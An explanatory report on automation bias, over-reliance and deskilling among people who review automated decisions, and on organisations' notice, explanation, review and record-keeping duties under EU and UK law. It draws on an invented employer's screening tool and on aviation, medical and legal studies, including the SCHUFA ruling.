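# Over-Reliance on Automated Decisions and the Transparency Duties of Organisations

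## Automated decisions, over-reliance and the duties at stake

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a member of staff confirms without real consideration. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to choose whom to interview, whom to lend to, which patients to treat first and who qualifies for a benefit. Psychologists and engineers study over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy justifies. Legislators and regulators require organisations that use these systems to tell people about them, explain their results, let a person reconsider the outcome and keep records. The research on over-reliance is relevant to these duties wherever an organisation counts on a person to catch the software's mistakes before a decision is made.

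### Automated decisions and decision support

Many systems support a person's decision instead of making it. Decision support is a system output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, that a person weighs with other information before deciding. A credit score is decision support if a loan officer considers it alongside the applicant's accounts and a letter about a recent illness, and is free to approve the loan despite a low score.

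Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate four steps that people often treat as one when they speak of "the algorithm's decision". A prediction estimates something, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A recommendation proposes a response, such as refusing the loan. A person or system makes the decision by adopting the proposal, and execution carries it out by sending the letter or freezing the account. The prediction may be inaccurate, the recommendation may rest on an attribute that the lender has no right to use, the loan officer may adopt it without thinking, and the execution may be impossible to undo. Decision support ends at the recommendation. Adopting the recommendation counts as a person's decision only if that person exercised some judgement in doing so.

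Automated decisions do not require machine learning. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes both systems that run on predefined rules and those that use AI. A council computer that refuses every claimant with savings above a set sum decides without human involvement, though it applies only one rule. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised school-leavers' grades with an algorithm based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients after comparing two sets of income records. A fixed rule is usually easier to explain than a learned model, but a refusal has the same effect on the claimant either way.

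### An invented employer

In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 2,500 job applications in a month, and a screening tool recommends rejecting 2,000 of them. A careful reading of the full files would show that 200 of those recommendations are wrong, but nobody at the firm knows how many are wrong or which ones.

Two reviewers check the 2,000 recommended rejections. Each has 150 hours for the work, so together they have 18,000 minutes, or 9 minutes a case. In that time a reviewer has to open the file, read it, compare it with the job's requirements and note a reason. The other 500 applicants go forward without this check. If the reviewers had to read all 2,500 files, they would have 7.2 minutes for each.

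Under the EU's AI Act, the company that developed the tool is its provider, and the employer that uses it on people is its deployer.

### Why organisations automate

The employer has legitimate reasons for buying the tool. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), published by Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, lists consistent decisions, efficiency and lower costs among the commercial aims that an organisation should weigh against the risks. Speed also matters to applicants, who would rather hear back in a week than in two months. A fixed scoring rule also gives identical files the same result, regardless of who is on duty or how late it is.

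People working unaided also make mistakes. They tire, they disagree with one another, and some of them are prejudiced. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) summarise experiments showing that, on average, people do better with an AI assistant than without one, yet the two together often do worse than the better of them would alone. The employer's tool may well improve on what its reviewers would do without it, but the reviewers may make the tool's results worse if they reverse more sound rejections than wrong ones. Average accuracy is therefore a weak argument for keeping a person in the process. Better arguments are that a person can consider circumstances missing from the data and hear an applicant's case.

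An organisation also cannot assume that its staff will correct a tool's bias. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system without that feature, and others saw none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones. Staff also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, which gives little reason to expect them to be fair when deciding alone.

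### In, on and over the loop

Once the employer has the tool, it must choose where to place its people in relation to the system. The usual terms are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", where the loop is the system's work.

A person in the loop approves each decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because no decision comes out without their contribution. For example, a reviewer is in the loop if a rejection email is sent only after they click "approve". This is the strongest and slowest position. It takes the invented employer 300 hours a month, and Darapaneni and colleagues warn that it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

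A person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. The process runs by default and the person can redirect or halt it, an arrangement Baum and Laux compare to a switch. Suppose the employer's rejection emails go out after two days unless a reviewer objects. An applicant can then be rejected because the reviewer did nothing, which could not happen when each email needed approval. This saves hours of work, but staff have to stay watchful over a process in which they take no active part. People do this badly for long stretches, especially when most alerts are false.

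A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its totals. A manager might set the screening criteria in January and read a monthly report on how many people the tool rejected and from which groups. This works at any volume, but it reveals individual harm late or never. By the time the report arrives, wrongly rejected applicants have already received their rejections, and a total of 2,000 rejections doesn't show whether 20 or 200 of them were wrong.

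These terms are not used consistently. The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing, and adds "out of the loop" for systems that nobody can override. Baum and Laux count periodic review, and limits that people set in advance, as forms of "on the loop". The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the EU's expert group on AI used "human in command" for the power to oversee a system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it, which is the nearest equivalent of "over". It is useful to keep "on" and "over" separate because someone who only reads totals cannot stop a particular applicant's rejection before it takes effect. A policy that promises a human "over the loop" should spell out what that human does. Many organisations will want a mixture of these arrangements, and Darapaneni and colleagues recommend choosing by stakes, with a human approving each case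 where the sums are large or the people vulnerable.

Human review is a person's examination of a single output, with power to change it. Human oversight includes review and all the other arrangements by which people monitor a system, intervene in it or stop it. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems to make oversight possible while the system is running. Someone who must approve every case is in the loop on Baum and Laux's definition, but is not overseeing the system if they click "approve" without judgement.

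### Over-reliance and its opposite

Much of the vocabulary for such failures goes back to *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Use means voluntarily switching an automated function on or off. Misuse means over-relying on automation, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. It doesn't imply bad faith, and even a conscientious reviewer can misuse a tool. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people working with the machine, who are left to do whatever it could not.

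Disuse often starts with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who overlook the base rate, meaning how common the thing to be detected is. Suppose one benefit claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a system flags every fraudulent claim along with 5% of the honest ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms for each fraudulent claim it catches. Staff who learn to ignore its alarms are responding sensibly to what they see, but they will also ignore the real cases.

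For a single piece of advice the definitions are simple. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is incorrect, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is correct, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets them out. In the employer's case, each of the 2,000 recommended rejections ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer confirms the rejection | Reviewer overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (1,800 cases) | Sound rejection stands | Reviewer rejects good advice (disuse) |
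| Tool wrong (200 cases) | Wrong rejection stands (misuse) | Reviewer catches the mistake |

Reviewers who confirm every rejection get 1,800 cases right and miss all 200 mistakes. Reviewers who overturn every rejection correct those 200 mistakes but also send 1,800 unsuitable applicants forward. If reviewers overturned one case in ten at random, they would disagree with the tool as often as it errs, but they would catch only about 20 of the 200 mistakes and reverse about 180 sound rejections. Good reliance therefore depends on telling right advice from wrong in each case.

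Extra information does not always help people to do this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined separate assessments of the car's photos and specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Even so, participants who could see the assessments agree followed the advice more often. Seeing them disagree did not change participants' decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Pricing cars and answering quiz-like questions are quite different from rejecting job applicants, and neither study shows how the two reviewers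 would behave. But both suggest that pushing staff to trust AI more, or to doubt it more, will not solve the problem by itself.

Over-reliance gets more attention in law and policy, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output and to discount contrary evidence or fail to look for it. Experiments have found this bias in flight crews and radiologists. Over-reliance is also harder to detect. An employer soon notices an applicant who was interviewed by mistake, but usually not one who was wrongly rejected at screening.

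### Four kinds of duty

A significant decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing them a job, a loan or a benefit. Laws in several places impose duties on organisations that make significant decisions with automated systems, and most of these duties fall into four kinds.

Notice is information that an organisation gives people before or when it uses a system on them. It helps applicants while they can still act on it, for instance by sending a fuller file or asking for a disability adjustment. An explanation comes after a particular decision and helps the person choose whether to accept or challenge it. The EDPS therefore wants explanations to be good enough for that person to understand, review and challenge the decision. Human review helps the person whose result may be wrong, and also the employer, which loses a good candidate with every wrong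 rejection.

Records serve a different audience of auditors, regulators and courts, who examine a decision months later without having seen it made. They also help the applicant. Darapaneni and colleagues name the burden of proof as a limit on people's chances of redress, and an applicant can hardly show that a reviewer ignored the file if the employer kept no record of what the tool recommended and what the reviewer did next.

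### How reliance can change the duties

Data protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. The exact boundary differs between laws, but a change in how staff behave can move a decision across it even if the software stays the same.

In March, the two reviewers open each file, read it against the job's requirements and sometimes overturn the tool. In June they are behind, the tool has usually been right, and they confirm each rejection in 20 seconds. The employer's policy describes the tool as decision support in both months. The EDPS would disagree about June, because it considers a process automated in effect if a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS advises deployers to presume a decision is automated wherever staff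 rely heavily on recommendations. This is practical advice, and the EDPS says that it is not interpreting the law. The EU's Court of Justice has nevertheless moved in a similar direction, holding in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Darapaneni and colleagues read the case as depending on the lender's adoption of the score "without more".

A high rate of agreement does not show whether the employer's reviewers are working as they did in March or as they did in June. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have been rubber-stamping the recommendations, or checking them carefully and finding that the tool was usually right. At the invented employer, even reviewers who made no mistakes would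 confirm 90% of the recommended rejections. March and June differ in what the reviewers did before they clicked, and that difference can determine whether the 2,000 people they rejected are entitled to an explanation and a fresh review.

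## How reliance on a system weakens human judgement

At the invented employer, reviewers who read each file in March were confirming rejections in 20 seconds by June. Nobody had told them to stop reading, and they would probably have said they were still using their own judgement. Psychologists first studied this kind of change in aircraft cockpits, where computers took over much of the monitoring long before employers used them to screen job applications. Later experiments with doctors and online workers have confirmed some of the early findings and qualified others.

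### Errors of commission and errors of omission

People who rely on an automated system can make errors of commission, by following its wrong advice, and errors of omission, by missing a problem it did not flag. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on both kinds of error. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point on the map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

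According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although an instrument on the same screen contradicted each one, and only one aided student followed none.

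Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. All the advantage came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. On the 12 where it failed, the aided students responded correctly to fewer than six, while the unaided students got nearly all right. An organisation that looked only at totals would call the aid a success and miss these errors. In hiring or lending, the people a tool misjudges are rarely the ones who benefit from its better average.

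The students followed the aid even though they underestimated how many events it announced. They estimated 81%, but the actual figure was 94%. If people defer to a system that they underrate, a warning that "the tool can make mistakes" is unlikely to make them defer much less.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all shut the engine down anyway, though they said afterwards that the message alone would not have been enough to justify it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had never appeared. A reviewer's sincere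 account of how they reached a decision may therefore be wrong.

A reviewer at the employer who confirms a wrong rejection makes an error of commission. An error of omission might occur when the tool fails to flag a request for a disability adjustment on the last page of a file, and the reviewer, who has come to depend on the flags, never reads that page. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the record contains no output to question.

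The effects of relying on a system can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and its test set deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening. Still, the result suggests that readers took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find.

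### Why people follow a wrong output

A person who follows a system's wrong advice may have skipped the check, checked and discounted what they saw, or looked at the contrary evidence without taking it in. Each of these can have several causes. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" partly for this reason. They argue that the term encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

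**Saving effort.** Confirming an automated rejection takes one click, while overturning it means opening the file, finding the mistake and often writing a justification. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of that extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand and planted errors in some. Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and the other half only had to mark it.

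Workers who had to type the figure rejected fewer suggestions. The extra effort discouraged necessary corrections, which let more errors through, but it also discouraged needless ones, so accuracy did not suffer. It was 68%, against 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for workers' characteristics. That trade-off might be acceptable for emissions data, but it is less so for the employer, because a missed error deprives someone of a chance at a job, while a needless correction means an extra interview for the firm.

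Laziness does not explain all of the missed errors. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because a bonus cannot help people see a mistake they do not understand.

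**Anchoring.** People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it. Researchers express the pull as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate)

Suppose a reviewer would give an applicant 40 points out of 100 on their own, the tool shows 70, and the reviewer settles on 55. The weight given to the tool is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the tool, and 1 means they adopted its score.

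Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 under the time pressure of a ten-second countdown and 0.41 without it.

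Moving halfway towards a second opinion is often sensible, since two independent estimates tend to be better than one. A weight near 0.5 therefore does not prove bias. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was wrong, although they moved less.

**Deference to apparent expertise.** Skitka suggested that people treat a computer as an authority, especially because they think it is smarter than they are. Some of this may be deference to advice in general. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

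People's attitudes to AI also seem to affect their judgement. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers had answered the questions about attitudes. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

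People find it harder to keep looking for errors when almost all of a system's outputs are right. They also tend to put in less effort when they share a task, and Skitka and her colleagues thought this "social loafing" might extend to working with a computer that people regard as a member of the team.

It is less clear how quickly attention fades. Beck and colleagues showed some workers three correct figures first and others three wrong ones, and found no effect on how they handled the next seven. Ten figures may be too few to reduce anyone's attention, whereas each of the employer's reviewers sees about a thousand files a month.

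Fear of blame may also lead people to defer to a system. Sánchez points out that a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. In many offices, overriding the tool is the riskier choice for the reviewer. Someone who confirms a bad rejection has followed the tool and past practice, while someone who overturns a sound one has their name on an exception. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the other causes.

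Making people accountable does not reliably help. When Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable in an experiment, their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt personally accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable. A line in a policy stating that reviewers "remain responsible" for the decision is more like the accountability imposed in the experiment than the accountability some pilots already felt.

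### How researchers measure automation bias

A person who agrees with a system's wrong output may have been misled by it, or might have made the same mistake without it. To tell the two apart, researchers have the same person judge the same cases twice, first alone and later with the system's advice. They count the judgements that changed from right to wrong after wrong advice.

Suppose one of the employer's reviewers reads 100 files without the tool, then again some weeks later with its recommendations. A panel has already decided the right answer for each file, and the tool is wrong on 20 of them.

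| | Files | Right alone | Right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Tool wrong | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| All files | 100 | 75 | 81 |

In this example, the tool corrected 12 of the reviewer's mistakes and caused 6 new ones, raising overall accuracy from 75% to 81%. The automation bias rate is 6% if it is measured across all 100 files. But the tool gave wrong advice on only 15 of the files that the reviewer judged correctly alone. The reviewer followed that advice in 6 of those 15 files, which is a rate of 40%.

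Both figures are correct, but the first depends heavily on how often the tool errs. If the tool is wrong on 2 files in 100, the first figure cannot exceed 2%, even if the reviewer accepts every error. The second is more useful to an organisation that relies on staff to catch mistakes. Published rates often use the first, so readers should check the denominator before treating a small percentage as reassuring.

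Rosbach and colleagues used the first, counting an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain DNA test. Of 560 aided estimates, 38 (about 7%) went from right to wrong after wrong advice, and 29 went from wrong to right after correct advice. On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average. With no time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the AI. There were 19 right-to-wrong changes both with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were further off with it.

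The 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard and colleagues reported in a 2012 review of studies in other medical fields. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who repeat a difficult judgement after two weeks sometimes give a different answer, and no group in the experiment repeated the task without advice.

### Wrong advice and trained professionals

In a simpler design, researchers give people correct advice on some cases and wrong advice on others, then compare the results. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers wrote the suggestions but presented them as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

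Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. These gaps are alarming, but part of each reflects the help that readers got from correct suggestions. Without knowing how the readers would have done alone, we cannot tell how many mistakes the wrong suggestions caused. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of a system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

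Experience offered more protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time in both conditions. The 30 readings in each group are too few to settle whether experts are immune, and the mammography results suggest they are not.

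More recent studies examine written advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rather than marks on an image. Checking a paragraph of diagnostic reasoning can take as much work as reaching a diagnosis from scratch, whereas checking a mark only takes a second look at one spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

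In one trial, physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and none had to use the advice. The training evidently did not protect them fully. The trial could not show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

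These findings do not show that professionals do worse with AI overall. Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The evidence of harm comes mostly from small experiments with artificially high error rates, while large trials have found benefits. Sánchez warns that this does not prove safety, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefit.

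### Rejecting good advice, and following it selectively

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. In a trial that Sánchez describes, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

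Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists were also reluctant to follow the AI. Only 67 of their 560 estimates crossed the 25% line to agree with an AI that had contradicted their earlier judgement. Psychologists call a general distrust of automated advice "algorithm aversion". Beck and colleagues cite research showing that it grows after people see an algorithm make a mistake, even when the algorithm performs better than people overall. At the employer, one embarrassing error in June could lead reviewers who had confirmed every decision to overturn too many in July.

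A reviewer can follow advice about some applicants and disregard it about others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term "selective adherence" for the tendency to follow advice about someone more readily when it fits a stereotype about that person's group. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they also followed advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

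Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. The evidence on selective adherence is therefore mixed, with one positive result and one negative one.

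Even so, an organisation has good reason to compare how often reviewers overturn decisions for different groups, because an average can completely hide a difference between them. If the employer's reviewers overturn 15% of rejections in one ethnic group and 5% in another of equal size, the overall rate is 10%. That is exactly the share of rejections that are wrong, so the reviewers would appear well calibrated despite the gap between the groups.

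### Loss of skill over time

Automation bias affects decisions that people make while using a system. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after long use of a system that does it. The best-known argument about deskilling comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she considered industrial plants where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automated the work because they regarded people as unreliable, but then relied on those same people for the cases they could not automate.

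Bainbridge pointed out that people who monitor an automated system need more skill than before, since they take over only when conditions are abnormal. Yet they get less practice, because the machine handles everything routine. Research on vigilance had also shown that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. As automation improves, failures become rarer and operators are less prepared for them.

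For decades this argument was mainly theoretical, with examples from aviation and process control. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published evidence from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. A common measure of a colonoscopy's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can become cancerous. The centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some examinations without it.

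Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 of these examinations (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

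The comparison has a serious weakness because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the result. For example, if doctors began to choose the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths to find. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have developed a habit, such as waiting for the highlight to appear, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

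*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI assistance, while they had it, and after it was removed. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, it measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for the mix of patients, neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before the AI.

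The two studies conflict less directly than they may seem to. The Polish doctors were still using the AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on it, since they found no more growths with it than without it.

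The Norwegian figures are also consistent with a moderate decline. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so the two ranges overlap. The result for inexperienced Norwegian doctors is even less certain, because several of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. For now, it is reasonable to treat deskilling from AI as a real possibility supported by one direct piece of evidence, and to doubt claims about how fast it happens.

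Most of what the employer's reviewers do has little in common with colonoscopy, but the Polish arrangement, in which staff use a system for most cases and work alone on the rest, is very common in offices. If the Polish result holds up, the cases that the tool cannot handle may get worse treatment after it is introduced than before.

### How an organisation loses its fallback

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on their software's automated functions. As the staff came to trust the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, practised less and checked its results less carefully. Each of these changes made them more dependent on it. Managers also became complacent, and because the software kept producing acceptable results, neither they nor the staff recognised how much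 knowledge they had lost. Meanwhile, the staff remained accountable for work they no longer fully understood. Because the study covers only one firm, it shows how skill erosion can happen but not how often it does.

Staff turnover can complete the process. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have their skills. At the employer, the two reviewers read thousands of applications before the tool arrived, so they know that an unusual career path sometimes belongs to an excellent candidate. Suppose both leave within three years, and their replacements have never seen an application without a recommendation next to it. The replacements learn how to operate the tool, what the score means and which reasons the form accepts, and in time they train the next recruits.

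A firm can lose the skill of judging candidates without any reviewer losing it, because the new reviewers never had it. A refresher course would not restore the skill, because the firm no longer employs anyone who could teach it. The firm has also lost its best way of noticing that the tool has got worse, since its staff learned what a good candidate looks like from the tool's recommendations.

The gap in skill may stay hidden until the tool breaks down, the provider withdraws it, or a rejected applicant asks for a fresh decision by someone who can judge the file independently. By then the employer may also have too few reviewers. If reading a file properly without the tool takes 20 minutes, 2,500 applications need about 833 hours a month, while the employer's two reviewers have 300 hours between them.

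### Signs that a manager can look for

Time per case is a better clue than the rate of agreement, but only at the extremes. A reviewer who confirms a rejection in 20 seconds cannot have read a file that takes several minutes to read. Speed is a weaker clue for reviewers who do look at the evidence. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the total time workers spent and their accuracy, although a more detailed analysis linked longer times to fewer missed errors.

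Each sign in the table below is a reason to look at individual cases, but each has at least one innocent explanation. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires a separate test.

| Problem | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Reviewers confirm cases without opening the file, or overturn far fewer once the form demands a written reason | The new form discourages needless corrections |
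| Anchoring | Reviewers' scores sit close to the tool's when they see it first, and spread out when they score blind | The tool draws attention to relevant evidence |
| Deference | Asked why they rejected someone, reviewers cite the score instead of anything in the file | They use the score as shorthand for reasons they know |
| Fading attention | Corrections drop towards the end of a shift | Easier cases arrive later in the day |
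| Fear of blame | Staff voice doubts to colleagues but confirm the output anyway | They checked further and resolved the doubt |
| Errors of omission | Problems that the tool did not flag come to light only through complaints | The file contained no trace of the problem |
| Rejecting good advice | Second readers often side with the tool against the reviewer | The second readers are deferring to the tool themselves |
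| Selective adherence | Reviewers overturn similar outputs more often for one group than another | The tool makes more mistakes about that group |
| Deskilling | The same staff do worse on unaided cases than they used to | The unaided cases have become harder |
| Lost fallback | Nobody on the team has done the task without the tool, and work stops when it is down | The organisation has a tested arrangement with outside staff |

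Deskilling is the hardest of these to establish later, because it requires a comparison with earlier performance. The Polish researchers could detect a decline only because the clinics had recorded how often doctors found adenomas before the AI arrived. An employer that has not yet switched on its screening tool can still have its reviewers judge a few hundred files unaided and keep the results, but after they have used the tool for a year, it is too late to measure how good they were without it.

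## Deciding whether a decision counts as automated in law

The invented employer's software logs every case. The June log shows that the two reviewers closed 1,500 of the 2,000 recommended rejections within 20 seconds, without opening the applicant's file. They opened the file in the other 500. The employer still describes the tool as decision support in its policy, but whether these rejections count as automated in law depends largely on what the reviewers did.

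To classify a decision, an organisation has to work out whether there is a decision, whether it is significant, and how much a person contributed to it. EU and UK data protection law and new rules in California and Colorado all use some version of this test. All four treat the rejection of a job applicant as significant, but they differ over how much a person has to do before the duties no longer apply. The EU's AI Act bases its duties on what an AI system is used for, regardless of what human reviewers do.

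### Is there a decision?

A company that only supplies scores may argue that its customers make the decisions, as SCHUFA, a German credit-reporting company, did before the EU's Court of Justice. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret.

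Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, which involved a woman who had been refused a loan, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it produces a credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, there would be a gap in protection, because the woman would have to ask the lender how the score was produced, and lenders generally don't know.

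Article 22 therefore still covers a score when an employee makes the final refusal, if the lender follows the score in nearly every case. The ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. Most screening providers process applicants' data on an employer's instructions, so the employer is responsible for the scores. A provider that keeps its own database of candidates and sells scores to many employers resembles SCHUFA much more closely.

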